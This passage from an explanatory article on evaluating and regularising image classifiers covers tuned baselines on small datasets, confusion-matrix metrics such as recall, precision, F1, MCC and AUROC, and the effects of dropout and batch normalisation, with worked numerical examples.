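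For each method and dataset, they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), the weight decay, the batch size and any settings specific to the method. Each search tried 100 or 250 combinations on validation images. They then retrained with the best settings and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, on separate test images, averaging 30 runs. The plain network's default settings were those common for large datasets, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

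| Dataset | Training images | Plain network, default settings | Plain network, tuned | Harmonic Networks, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ciFAIR-10) | 500 | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.0% |
| Bird species | 5,994 | 53.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions | 560 | 57.3% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| Satellite images | 500 | 83.5% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Medieval handwriting | 600 | 48.1% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
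| Average | | 57.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Tuning raised the plain network's average by 12.5 points. Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns, were the only method that clearly beat the tuned network. All ten methods averaged higher than the plain network with default settings, so each would have seemed like an improvement if the plain network had not been tuned.

Published comparisons had contained this mistake. The paper that introduced the cosine loss, one of the ten methods, reported 67.6% accuracy for it on the bird species and 51.9% for the plain network, an apparent gain of almost 16 points. Brigato and colleagues got a similar 66.9% for the cosine loss, but their tuned plain network reached 70.8%, about 4 points higher.

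The tuned settings suggest that the defaults did badly because small datasets need stronger regularisation than large ones. In one set of searches, the best weight decay was between 0.002 and 0.06, at least 20 times the default, and the best learning rates were below 0.005. But the searches changed several settings at once, so the 12.5 points can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

Brigato and colleagues also evaluated a grid of learning rates and weight decays directly on the ciFAIR-10 test images. The best combination reached about 58%, compared with 55.2% for the settings chosen on validation images. Part of that difference probably comes from choosing the combination by its test score, and they warn against treating such a maximum as achievable performance. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with six datasets and eight methods, had already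 found that the tuned plain network beat all but one of the methods.

Interest in training on few images from scratch has since declined. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reviews a series of competitions that included classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 training images per class. The organisers dropped the classification task from the final edition in 2023 because competitors had moved on to tasks such as object detection. The 2026 studies of X-rays and underwater pictures both started from pretrained networks.

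Pretraining does not always beat training from scratch. In the 2022 benchmark, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 75.9% on the skin lesions, six points above the best method trained from scratch. On the medieval handwriting, which looks nothing like ImageNet's photographs, it scored 75.2%, two points below the best from-scratch method.

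## What a confusion matrix adds

Accuracy doesn't show which classes the mistakes fall in. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into a common class and a rare one might label every training image correctly, then get 97 of 100 common test images and 4 of 10 rare ones right. Its test accuracy would be 101/110, or 91.8%. A program that always answered "common" would score 90.9%.

A confusion matrix shows the same 110 results with a row for each true class and a column for each label:

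| True class | Labelled common | Labelled rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Rare | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 103 | 7 | 110 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right counts correct predictions, and every other cell counts mistakes. The matrix for the training images has only zeros off the diagonal, so it adds nothing to the training accuracy of 100%.

The network beats the constant answer by only one image, because it finds four rare images and mislabels three common ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad, the network's nine are slightly better than the constant answer's ten. If missing a rare image is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 63 for the network and 100 for the constant answer.

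### Rows and columns

Recall is the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly, calculated from a row of the matrix. Here it is 97% for the common class and 4/10 (40%) for the rare one. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class, calculated from a column. It is 97/103 (94%) for "common" and 4/7 (57%) for "rare". Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls, is 68.5%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always answers "common", which has recalls of 100% and 0%.

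The rows also show where the network relied on memorisation. The generalisation gap equals the average memorisation score, both overall and within each class. With a training recall of 100% for both classes, the gap is 3 points for common images and 60 for rare ones, compared with 8 overall. Being in the training set therefore made a rare image much more likely to be labelled correctly. This memorisation isn't necessarily harmful. If Feldman is right, a network that had not memorised its rare training images might have found fewer than four of the ten.

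Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found a similar difference in 30 two-class tabular datasets. Their small networks reached about 100% training recall on both classes, but test recall was generally lower for the rare class. The difference tended to shrink as the classes became more equal in size.

### Where the mistakes land

Suppose that the common class is pets, half of them cats and half dogs, that the rare class is foxes, and that the network labels the three animals separately:

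| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Fox | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Merging cats and dogs gives the first matrix again, but accuracy with the two classes separate is 90/110, or 81.8%. Eleven of the 20 mistakes are between cats and dogs, and the classifier predicts "dog" for five of the six missed foxes.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use a confusion matrix to check language models that label political texts. They look for classes a model assigns too often or too rarely, and pairs it mixes up in both directions.

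At the extreme, the network never assigns a class, and that class's column is empty. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) notes that under extreme imbalance a classifier may give the common answer every time and still have high accuracy. The training matrix helps to explain why a column is empty. If no training image gets the label "fox" either, the network never learned the class, which suggests imbalance or too little training. If the network labels every training fox correctly but no test fox, it has probably memorised the training foxes individually, or the test foxes come from a different source. With so few images, chance is also a possible explanation, since a network that recognises one fox in five will miss all ten test foxes about 11% of the time.

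When a network confuses cats with dogs in both directions, the classes may look alike or some labels may be wrong. The matrix can't separate these causes, because people also tend to mislabel images that are hard to tell apart. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses this idea to simulate realistic labelling errors, by changing labels mostly to classes that a trained network confuses with the true one. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) reports wrong labels in the standard test sets of CIFAR, ImageNet and MNIST, and images that show several kinds of object but have only one label. If a photograph of a cat and a dog has the label "dog", the matrix counts a prediction of "cat" as a mistake.

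Looking at the images is the most direct check. Tai and Li review five of the affected cases for each pattern, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and compare each with the written definitions of the classes. This can show whether the model or the label is wrong. If the definitions don't settle the case, the classes themselves are unclear. For one set of definitions that Tai and Li examined, the original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders working only from the published definitions reached about 0.43. A network given labels that inconsistent would probably confuse the same classes however it was trained.

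Retraining with other seeds helps separate these causes from memorisation. If the mistakes on new images change with each seed, the network is probably relying on details of its training images or its random starting weights. Mistakes that stay on the same images suggest overlapping classes, wrong labels or a shortcut that every network learned.

A network trained on imbalanced classes tends to mislabel rarer classes as the most common one, because it makes fewer mistakes by giving the common answer when unsure. But cats and dogs are equally common here, so imbalance can't explain why the network labeled five of the misclassified foxes as dogs and only one as a cat. Foxes may look more like dogs than like cats. The split could also be luck, since six coin tosses split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

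Class overlap often matters more than imbalance, according to *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025). One of the datasets tested by Mustapha and colleagues fits that view. Its common class was 110 times as large as its rare one, but the two were well separated, and the network recognised both on test data.

The probabilities for the missed foxes also help show whether they can be recovered. If "fox" is a close second each time, the network has learned something about foxes, and a different decision threshold might recover them. If the probability of "fox" is near zero, changing the threshold won't help much.

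Another check is to compare the mistakes on training and held-out images. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) reports much the same error pattern in the training, validation and test images for a network trained from scratch on retinal scans, and so finds no strong evidence that late overfitting alone explains the errors. This comparison is impossible for a network with 100% training accuracy, which makes no training mistakes, but cross-validation can still provide held-out mistakes to study without looking at the test set.

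### Ten images are few

The rare row contains only ten images, so its 40% recall has a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69%. For the common class, the interval is 92% to 99%. The 57% precision is based on only seven images, and its interval is 25% to 84%.

Classifying one more rare image correctly would raise accuracy by 0.9 points, balanced accuracy by 5 and rare-class recall by 10. A network whose true recall is 40% will correctly classify six or more of ten rare images about one time in six, so a rise from 40% to 60% after a change in training could easily be noise. Measuring a recall near 40% to within 10 points takes about 90 rare images.

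A test set can be large while one of its classes remains rare, as *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out. Adding images of the common classes doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rare one. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) describes a way to calculate the uncertainty of any measure based on the confusion matrix, using only the matrix.

Leakage can mislead in another way, by making the test matrix nearly diagonal like the training one.

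### One number for the whole matrix

Macro F1 is a common summary measure. A class's F1 score combines its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0.96 for the common class and 0.47 for the rare one. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.71, while always predicting the common class would score 0.48. Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes before computing F1, so it equals accuracy when each image has one label. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that micro-averages can hide poor results on small classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists two formulas called macro F1. The other one computes F1 from the average precision and average recall, which gives 0.72 here.

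The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted classes. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. For the 110 images it is

(97 × 4 − 3 × 6) / √(100 × 10 × 103 × 7) = 0.44.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, but it is undefined for a classifier that always predicts the common class, because the "rare" column is empty and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as 0.

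These measures react differently to the mix of classes in the test set. The table keeps the two recalls at 97% and 40% and changes only the number of images:

| Measure | 100 common, 100 rare | 100 common, 10 rare | 1,000 common, 10 rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Precision, rare class | 93% | 57% | 12% |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
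| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

Balanced accuracy stays constant, which makes it useful for comparing results across test sets with different class mixes. But it doesn't show that, in the last column, 30 of the 34 images the classifier labels "rare" are false alarms. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) warn about this weakness in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. MCC does fall in that case, and Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue that it is the better choice in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

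*Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), which sorts dental X-rays into four classes, uses macro F1 as its main measure and calls it robust to imbalance. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, but it still depends on the class mix, as the table shows, because each class's precision depends on that mix.

### Thresholds and probabilities

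A confusion matrix describes the classifier at one decision threshold. With two classes, an image is usually labelled "rare" when that class gets a probability above 50%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applied five thresholds to one fixed set of scores for 2,000 simulated cases, 10% of them in the rarer class. At a threshold of 50%, recall was 82% and precision was 60%. At 28%, recall was 95% and precision was 35%. When a missed case was weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold chosen for the best F1 had the highest total penalty of the five.

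The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Buturović used for the X-rays, doesn't require choosing a threshold. In the example, it is the share of the 1,000 pairs of one rare and one common image in which the rare image gets the higher score for "rare". The confusion matrix only narrows the AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.98. The four rare images that the network found score higher than the 97 common images it labelled correctly, so 388 pairs are in the right order. The six missed images score lower than the three false alarms, so 18 pairs are in the wrong order. The order of the other 594 pairs is unknown. If the AUROC were 0.98, a lower threshold would recover all six missed images without any new false alarms. If it were 0.39, those six would score lower than every common image, and a threshold low enough to find them all would label everything "rare".

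Some researchers distrust AUROC when one class is rare. Liu and colleagues point out that it measures false alarms as a share of all images from the common class, which can be small even when false alarms are numerous. In the table above, that share is 3% in every column, while precision falls from 93% to 12%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, because it measures only how well a model ranks cases. They are right about what it measures, but someone who must act on each "rare" label also needs to know how many of those labels are correct.

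AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of the same predictions by stretching or shrinking the scores. All three had an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 76.9%, but only one had well-calibrated probabilities. A confusion matrix doesn't show the probabilities either, so it would not reveal that in some of the retinal study's mistakes, the model gave the wrong class a probability of 50% to 80% and the true class less than 30%.

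### Choosing measures

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives the broadest guidance for images and is the result of surveys and workshops among 73 experts, mostly in biomedical imaging. For image classification it recommends a measure covering all classes, usually a measure for each class, and AUROC, plus a measure of calibration if people will use the probabilities. It also recommends publishing the full confusion matrix. When some confusions are worse than others, it recommends expected cost, which weights each kind of mistake, as in the calculation that gave totals of 63 and 100. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, repeat the advice not to rely on a single measure. They report that about a quarter of biomedical image competitions between 2018 and 2022 justified their measures by common use, and more than half gave no reason.

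Baygin and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) or balanced accuracy for overall decisions when classes are unequal in size, and macro F1 or balanced accuracy when there are several classes and the small ones matter. Their reporting checklist includes the number of test cases in each class, how the threshold was chosen and an interval for each result. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that MCC should be the standard measure for two-class problems.

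For medical predictions with two outcomes, Van Calster and colleagues warn against F1, balanced accuracy and MCC. They recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and net benefit, which weighs true positives against false alarms. They object that a model with worse probabilities can score better on the measures they reject, and show this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery above a probability of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. The model's estimates were too low for the women in the test data. Correcting them raised recall but worsened accuracy, F1 and MCC, because those measures don't apply the nine-to-one weighting.

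The objection is weaker for a classifier that chooses the more probable of two classes when all mistakes are equally bad, because accuracy suits a 50% threshold. Balanced accuracy suits a threshold equal to the share of rare images in the test set, which is about 9% in the example. With well-calibrated probabilities, labeling an image "rare" whenever its probability of being rare exceeds 9% therefore gives the highest balanced accuracy.

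## Does dropout improve accuracy on new images?

The forum user's 99% training accuracy doesn't show whether dropout improved accuracy on new images. In most experiments, dropout helps when the training set is neither very small nor very large for the network. The evidence is weakest for datasets of a few hundred images.

### What dropout does to a layer

Suppose four units in a layer output 2, 4, 1 and 3 for an image, and a unit in the next layer adds them to get 10. With a drop rate of 0.5, the software randomly sets each of the four outputs to zero with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It then divides the remaining outputs by 1 minus the drop rate, which doubles them. If the second and fourth units are dropped, 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and the next unit receives 6. If the first and third are dropped, it receives 14. The division keeps the average over all 16 possible outcomes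 at 10, the same as without dropout.

The software draws a new random mask at every training step, and each step adjusts the weights as if the dropped units didn't exist. After training, the software stops masking and dividing, so the network uses all four units and the next unit receives 10 every time.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) instead left the surviving outputs unchanged during training and shrank the weights afterwards, which gives the same average. They also used p for the probability of keeping a unit, while Birchfield and most current software use it for the probability of dropping one. A setting of 0.8 copied from the 2014 paper into current software would therefore drop 80% of the units instead of 20%.

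### Why it might help

Srivastava and colleagues think dropout works mainly by breaking up groups of units that depend on each other. In ordinary training, one unit can learn to correct another's mistakes on particular training pictures, but those corrections may fail on new pictures. Dropout removes units at random, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. They compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

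In one experiment, two networks with 256 hidden units, one trained with dropout and one without, learned to reproduce pictures of handwritten digits. Few units in the network without dropout seemed to detect anything recognisable, while units in the dropout network responded to edges, strokes and spots. But the two networks reproduced new digits about equally well, so the more recognisable features did not improve performance on that task.

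The other proposed reason that dropout helps is averaging. Each mask leaves a smaller, "thinned" network, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, or 16 for the layer of four. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves accuracy, and the full network's prediction approximates an average over all the thinned ones. But the thinned networks share weights, and training never samples most of them, so they differ less than separately trained networks would.

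The 2014 results on large image collections were strong. These are test errors for convolutional networks trained without altered copies of the pictures:

| Collection | No dropout | Dropout in the fully connected layers | Dropout in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

Srivastava and colleagues also compared dropout with other regularisation methods on the MNIST digits, choosing the strength of each method on validation images. Adding dropout to weight decay lowered the test error from 1.62% to 1.25%, and adding it to a cap on the size of each unit's weights lowered the error from 1.35% to 1.05%. These reductions amount to 37 and 30 fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits. These experiments had between 50,000 and 600,000 training images, far more than the datasets where people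 usually worry about 99% training accuracy.

### An exact result for linear regression

For most networks nobody can write down in a usable formula what dropout does to the loss. Linear regression is an exception. The model multiplies each input x by a weight θ, adds up the products and tries to match a number y. With drop rate d on the inputs, the squared error averaged over all masks is

(prediction − y)² + d/(1 − d) × Σ (θx)²,

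where the prediction uses all the inputs and the sum runs over them. Dropout therefore has the same average effect as adding a penalty to the loss.

In the example with contributions of 2, 4, 1 and 3, suppose the correct answer is 10. The full model is right, but at a drop rate of 0.5 the penalty is 4 + 16 + 1 + 9 = 30. Four equal contributions of 2.5 would also add up to 10, with a penalty of 25, while a single contribution of 10 would have a penalty of 100. The penalty is therefore lower when a prediction is spread over many inputs, which fits the idea that dropout discourages reliance on a few units.

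The formula also links dropout to weight decay. If every input has an average square of 1, the penalty is a multiple of the sum of squared weights, known as a ridge penalty. Otherwise, it penalizes weights attached to large inputs more heavily, so it depends on the data. A drop rate of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty strength of 0.25, and a rate of 0.5 corresponds to a strength of 1.

In a master's thesis from Delft, *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, Zhao (2021) derives this result and checks it on Californian house prices. With enough training examples, models trained with dropout behaved almost identically to models trained with the matching penalty. Zhao also shows that the formula doesn't extend to image classifiers, because with any non-linearity the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of units.

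### One network, six training-set sizes

A good regulariser should allow a large network to be trained on a small dataset, and Srivastava and colleagues tested whether dropout does. They trained the same fully connected network on separate training sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 MNIST digits, with a drop rate of 0.5 for the hidden units and 0.2 for the input pixels. The network has about 4 million weights, or 40,000 per image in the smallest training set.

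Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits. As the training set grew, the gain from dropout rose to a maximum and then shrank.

Their explanation is that a network with this many weights can memorise a few hundred pictures despite the noise from dropout, while with very many pictures overfitting is not much of a problem even without dropout. Dropout helps most in between, at what they call a "sweet spot", whose position depends on the network and the drop rate. The experiment used only one network and one set of drop rates, so it doesn't show that dropout is useless for 500 images. A smaller network might have its sweet spot at that number.

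Zhao repeated the experiment ten times at each dataset size and got the same pattern, but had to guess some settings that the 2014 paper doesn't list. Zhao then trained 100 networks per setting on artificial data, where each example was a list of two or ten numbers from one of two overlapping classes. Dropout again helped mainly at middle dataset sizes, and the range where it helped depended on the width of the network. On one of these tasks, networks with 10 units per hidden layer needed about 100 examples before dropout helped, while networks with 1,000 units per layer needed at least 1,000.

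Dropout needed the most data to help in the networks that overfitted most, which makes it less promising for fixing an oversized network. With 1,000 training examples and no dropout, the networks with 10 units had a generalisation gap below 10 points, and those with 1,000 units had a gap of about 30 points.

In networks trained on ten examples of two numbers each, dropout narrowed the gap between training and test performance but also lowered test accuracy. Zhao defines a "regularization effect" as a smaller gap, so this result counts as one despite the lower accuracy.

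Another of Zhao's tasks had ten numbers per example, and only the last carried information about the class. On small training sets, dropout seemed to make the networks rely more on the nine useless numbers. This may be partly because Zhao also applied the drop rate of 0.5 to the inputs, so the only informative number was missing at half of the training steps. The result may not carry over to photographs, because an image has thousands of pixels that share information and losing some of them matters less.

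It is still unclear why dropout fails on small training sets. Zhao suggests that a large network can arrange its weights so that the penalty is small on a few training examples and large elsewhere, so it overfits the penalty too. But Zhao doesn't think this explains the whole pattern.

### The training accuracy in the log

Logged training accuracy usually understates how well the finished network fits its training images, because dropout is still on when the accuracy is measured. The logged loss can also differ from the loss measured on the same data afterwards. A reply to mgilson's (2017) question on a statistics forum, *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, named dropout as one possible cause.

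Suppose that four runs on the same pictures give these results:

| Run | Training accuracy in the log | Training accuracy, dropout off | Validation accuracy | Gap, dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 99% | 99% | 78% | 21 points |
| Light dropout | 90% | 99% | 78% | 21 points |
| Heavy dropout | 80% | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Light dropout in another layer | 91% | 99% | 82% | 17 points |

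Light dropout leaves the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new pictures at 21 points, although the training log shows it falling to 12. The finished network still fits 99% of its training pictures. Heavy dropout does cut the gap to 12 points, but the network labels new pictures no better than before. Only the last run improves accuracy on new pictures, and its gap is larger than the one with heavy dropout.

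The opposite mistake is to leave dropout on when measuring validation accuracy. Birchfield warns that this happens if the programmer forgets to switch the network to evaluation mode. The network then classifies new images with random units disabled, which makes dropout look worse than it is.

A fall in training accuracy doesn't help to choose a drop rate, even when the accuracy is measured properly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, trained a vision transformer called ViT-B on ImageNet at a series of drop rates. Training accuracy fell steadily as the rate went up, while test accuracy rose until the rate reached 0.15 and then fell. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found test error roughly flat for drop rates between 0.2 and 0.6. At much higher rates, training error rose as well, because too few units were left to learn the task.

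### Tests on very small image sets

Birchfield tested dropout on the 12 noisy pictures of plus signs and circles. The original network passed only 32 numbers to its final layer, which left little to drop, so Birchfield added a layer of 64 units and applied dropout to it at a rate of 0.5. Over eight seeds, validation accuracy averaged 62.8% ± 7.0 without dropout and 70.2% ± 8.0 with it.

How convincing the 7.4-point gain is depends on what "±" means. Birchfield doesn't define it there, but an exercise in the same chapter speaks of standard deviations between seeds, and a table of eight-seed results in a later chapter labels the corresponding column "std". If these are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is

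√((7.0² + 8.0²)/8) ≈ 3.8 points,

and the gain is 1.97 standard errors. With so few runs, that gives a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 15 points. Dropout probably helped here, but it might have done nothing. If the figures were themselves standard errors, the gain would be only 0.7 standard errors, which is no evidence at all. Twenty seeds per version with the same averages and spread would have put the gain at about three standard errors.

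Dropout's gain also looks modest compared with the alternatives. In single runs, the original network reached 84.0% with weight decay and 95.3% when trained with flipped and rotated copies of the pictures. Results vary enough between seeds that a single run can be several points off, but 95.3% is about three standard deviations above the dropout average.

Birchfield's photographs of cats and trucks, 40 of each, are closer to what people usually train on. Every version except the one with weight decay alone fitted all 80 training photographs. These are the validation accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

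| Remedy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three together | 82.3% |
| Altered copies of the photographs | 80.6% |
| None | 78.8% |
| Dropout | 77.9% |
| Weight decay | 75.9% |

Birchfield writes that dropout alone recovered a modest amount of validation accuracy, but the table shows a loss of 0.9 points. A gain or loss that small over three seeds could easily be chance. The best result, 82.3%, came from combining dropout, weight decay and altered copies, which Birchfield takes as a sign that the three reinforce each other. They may, but there is no run with only weight decay and altered copies, so we can't tell whether dropout contributed.

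In a broader comparison, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026, *Regularisation in neural networks*) tested nine regularisation techniques on ten datasets, some of images and some of numerical measurements, with both fully connected and convolutional networks. They too conclude that dropout "may be ineffective on smaller models and datasets", and that in many cases regularisation made results worse. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, improved results only on the image datasets, and adding a penalty to the loss helped only on the numerical ones.

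The finding about penalties seems to conflict with the results of Brigato and colleagues, whose best settings for small image collections included far more weight decay than usual. Tuning may explain the difference, because they searched for the weight decay and learning rate together. Dropout may need equally careful tuning, and a fair test would tune the network without dropout just as thoroughly.

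The best drop rate is hard to find. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures test accuracy on CIFAR-10 across a range of drop rates and reports a noisy curve with three peaks, at about 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35. The paper links the peaks to changes in the networks' boundaries between classes. Noise between runs could also produce such peaks, and a hundred validation images would be too few to tell a real peak from one caused by chance.

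### Dropout and batch normalisation

Many image networks, including the ResNet-18 that the forum user trained, contain batch normalisation. During training, it shifts and scales each channel's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages of the training batches' means and variances instead. Dropout can make the stored variances wrong, because it keeps the mean of a unit's output the same in training and use but not the variance.

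Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, work out the size of the mismatch. If a unit's output has mean m and variance V, then with drop rate d its variance during training is

(V + d × m²)/(1 − d).

With m = 1, V = 1 and a drop rate of 0.5, the variance is 3 during training and 1 afterwards. A batch normalisation layer that follows still uses the stored value of 3 after training, so it divides by too much and gives the next layer numbers with a third of the variance they had during training. At a drop rate of 0.1, the training variance is only 1.22, so the mismatch is much smaller.

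The position of dropout in the network therefore matters. A residual network such as ResNet-18 is built from blocks that each add their result to their input. If dropout acts inside a block after the last batch normalisation, the next normalisation layer receives the altered result added to the block's unaltered input. When that input also has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4 in training and 2 in use, so the ratio improves from a third to a half. Kim and colleagues recommend one dropout layer per block, after its last batch normalisation and before its last weight layer. Dropout in the recommended places improved accuracy on datasets ranging from pet photographs to ImageNet, while dropout in other positions made the networks worse. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research on residual networks that reported both gains and losses from dropout, depending on its position.

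Recomputing batch normalization's stored variances with dropout switched off after training can also help, and it takes little computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did this in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* and reached the best accuracy then known on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without data augmentation.

Dropout may also help less in networks that use batch normalisation, which already adds similar noise to training because its averages change from batch to batch. Larger batches have steadier averages and so add less noise. Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018) reports that a ResNet-18 did much worse on validation images with batches of 1,024 pictures than with batches of 128, and that adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each residual block made up much of the difference. A classifier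 trained on a few hundred pictures rarely needs such large batches, so it probably gets plenty of noise from batch normalisation already.

Dropout just before the final layer avoids the variance problem, because no batch normalisation follows it. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) added dropout there at a rate of 0.2 to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels replaced at random. They used probes, simple classifiers that read the outputs of a single layer, to measure how well the true labels can still be predicted from the inner layers after a network has memorised wrong ones. The probe results did not differ significantly with and without dropout.

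Ketha and Ramaswamy call these experiments preliminary. They tested only one mild drop rate in one position, and their finding concerns the probes, so it is poor evidence of how tuned dropout affects a ResNet-18's own accuracy on correctly labelled images. But it suggests that mild dropout at the end of the network has little effect on what the earlier layers learn.

### Wrong labels and the best drop rate

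In theory, wrong labels strengthen the case for dropout. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derive exact equations for a network with one hidden layer. A fixed teacher network produces the correct answers, and random noise with standard deviation σ distorts them. A student network learns from the distorted answers. It has more hidden units than the teacher, so it has spare capacity to fit the noise.

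Each student unit picks up some of the teacher's pattern and some noise. Without dropout, all the units learn from the same examples and pick up similar noise, which adds up in the network's output. With dropout, each unit misses some examples that the others learn from, so their errors have less in common and partly cancel. For example, if two units' errors each have a variance of 1, the average of the errors has a variance of 1 when they are identical and 0.5 when they are unrelated.

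The price is that every unit trains on fewer examples and learns the teacher's pattern less well. The best drop rate balances the two effects. When the teacher has one unit and the learning rate is 1, Mori and Mignacco's formula for the start of training simplifies to

best drop rate = 1 − 12/(a + √(a(a + 32(K − 1)))), with a = 3 + 9σ²,

where K is the number of student units. (If the formula gives a negative number, the best rate is zero.) For a student with two units, the best rate is 0.09 without noise, 0.23 when σ is 0.3 and 0.66 when σ is 1, which is noise about 1.7 times as large as the variation in the correct answers. More units also call for more dropout. With ten units and no noise, the best rate is already 0.63.

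For linear regression, *DropoutTS* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, similarly argues that the best strength of the dropout penalty rises with the noise in the data, so a single drop rate cannot suit both clean and noisy examples.

For image classifiers, this suggests trying higher drop rates when many labels are doubtful. It is less informative about small collections, because every training step in Mori and Mignacco's model uses a fresh example, so the student has no chance to memorise any. A classifier that goes through 300 photographs 50 times can memorise them, and the MNIST results at 100 and 500 digits show that dropout may then be too weak to prevent this. If Feldman is right about rare images, preventing memorisation might not even be desirable when the labels are correct and the pictures unusual.

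### Dropout for part of the training

Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout needs to run throughout training. They used ImageNet, whose 1.2 million training images are hard for small networks to fit. Using dropout throughout training lowered these networks' accuracy. A small vision transformer, ViT-T, scored 73.9% without dropout, 67.9% with a drop rate of 0.1 throughout training, and 74.3% with dropout only at the start. The 0.4-point gain from early dropout is small but larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.14 points.

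They explain the gain by the direction of the training steps. Each step uses only one batch of images, so it points somewhat away from the best direction for the whole training set. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout made the directions more consistent from batch to batch and closer to the best one. After that it made them worse, which is why switching it off helped the network fit its training images more closely.

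A classifier with 99% training accuracy doesn't need to fit its training data more closely, so the reverse schedule, late dropout, is more relevant to it. Liu and colleagues tried this on larger networks that overfit ImageNet, using stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of a network at random. The larger ViT-B scored 77.0% without stochastic depth, 81.6% with it throughout and 82.3% when it started only after the first 50 epochs. Another large network gained 0.6 points from the same delay.

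Most of the benefit in these figures came from using stochastic depth, and its timing added less than a point. The large networks had roughly 50 to 70 weights per training image, while the textbook's cat-and-dog classifier has nearly 800. Liu and colleagues also found that the best drop rate rises as the training set shrinks, but even a modest fraction of ImageNet is much larger than a dataset with 40 photographs per class.

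## Does class balancing improve the classifier or shift its errors?

The network in the 110-image example labelled 97 of 100 common test images correctly but only 4 of 10 rare ones. Suppose its owner trains it again on the same pictures, with the rare class now counting for more, and gets this matrix:

| True class | Labelled common | Labelled rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 10 | 100 |
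| Rare | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 18 | 110 |

The network has gained four rare images and lost seven common ones. The usual measures disagree about whether that is progress:

| Measure | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 89.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Recall, rare class | 40% | 80% |
| Precision, rare class | 57% | 44% |
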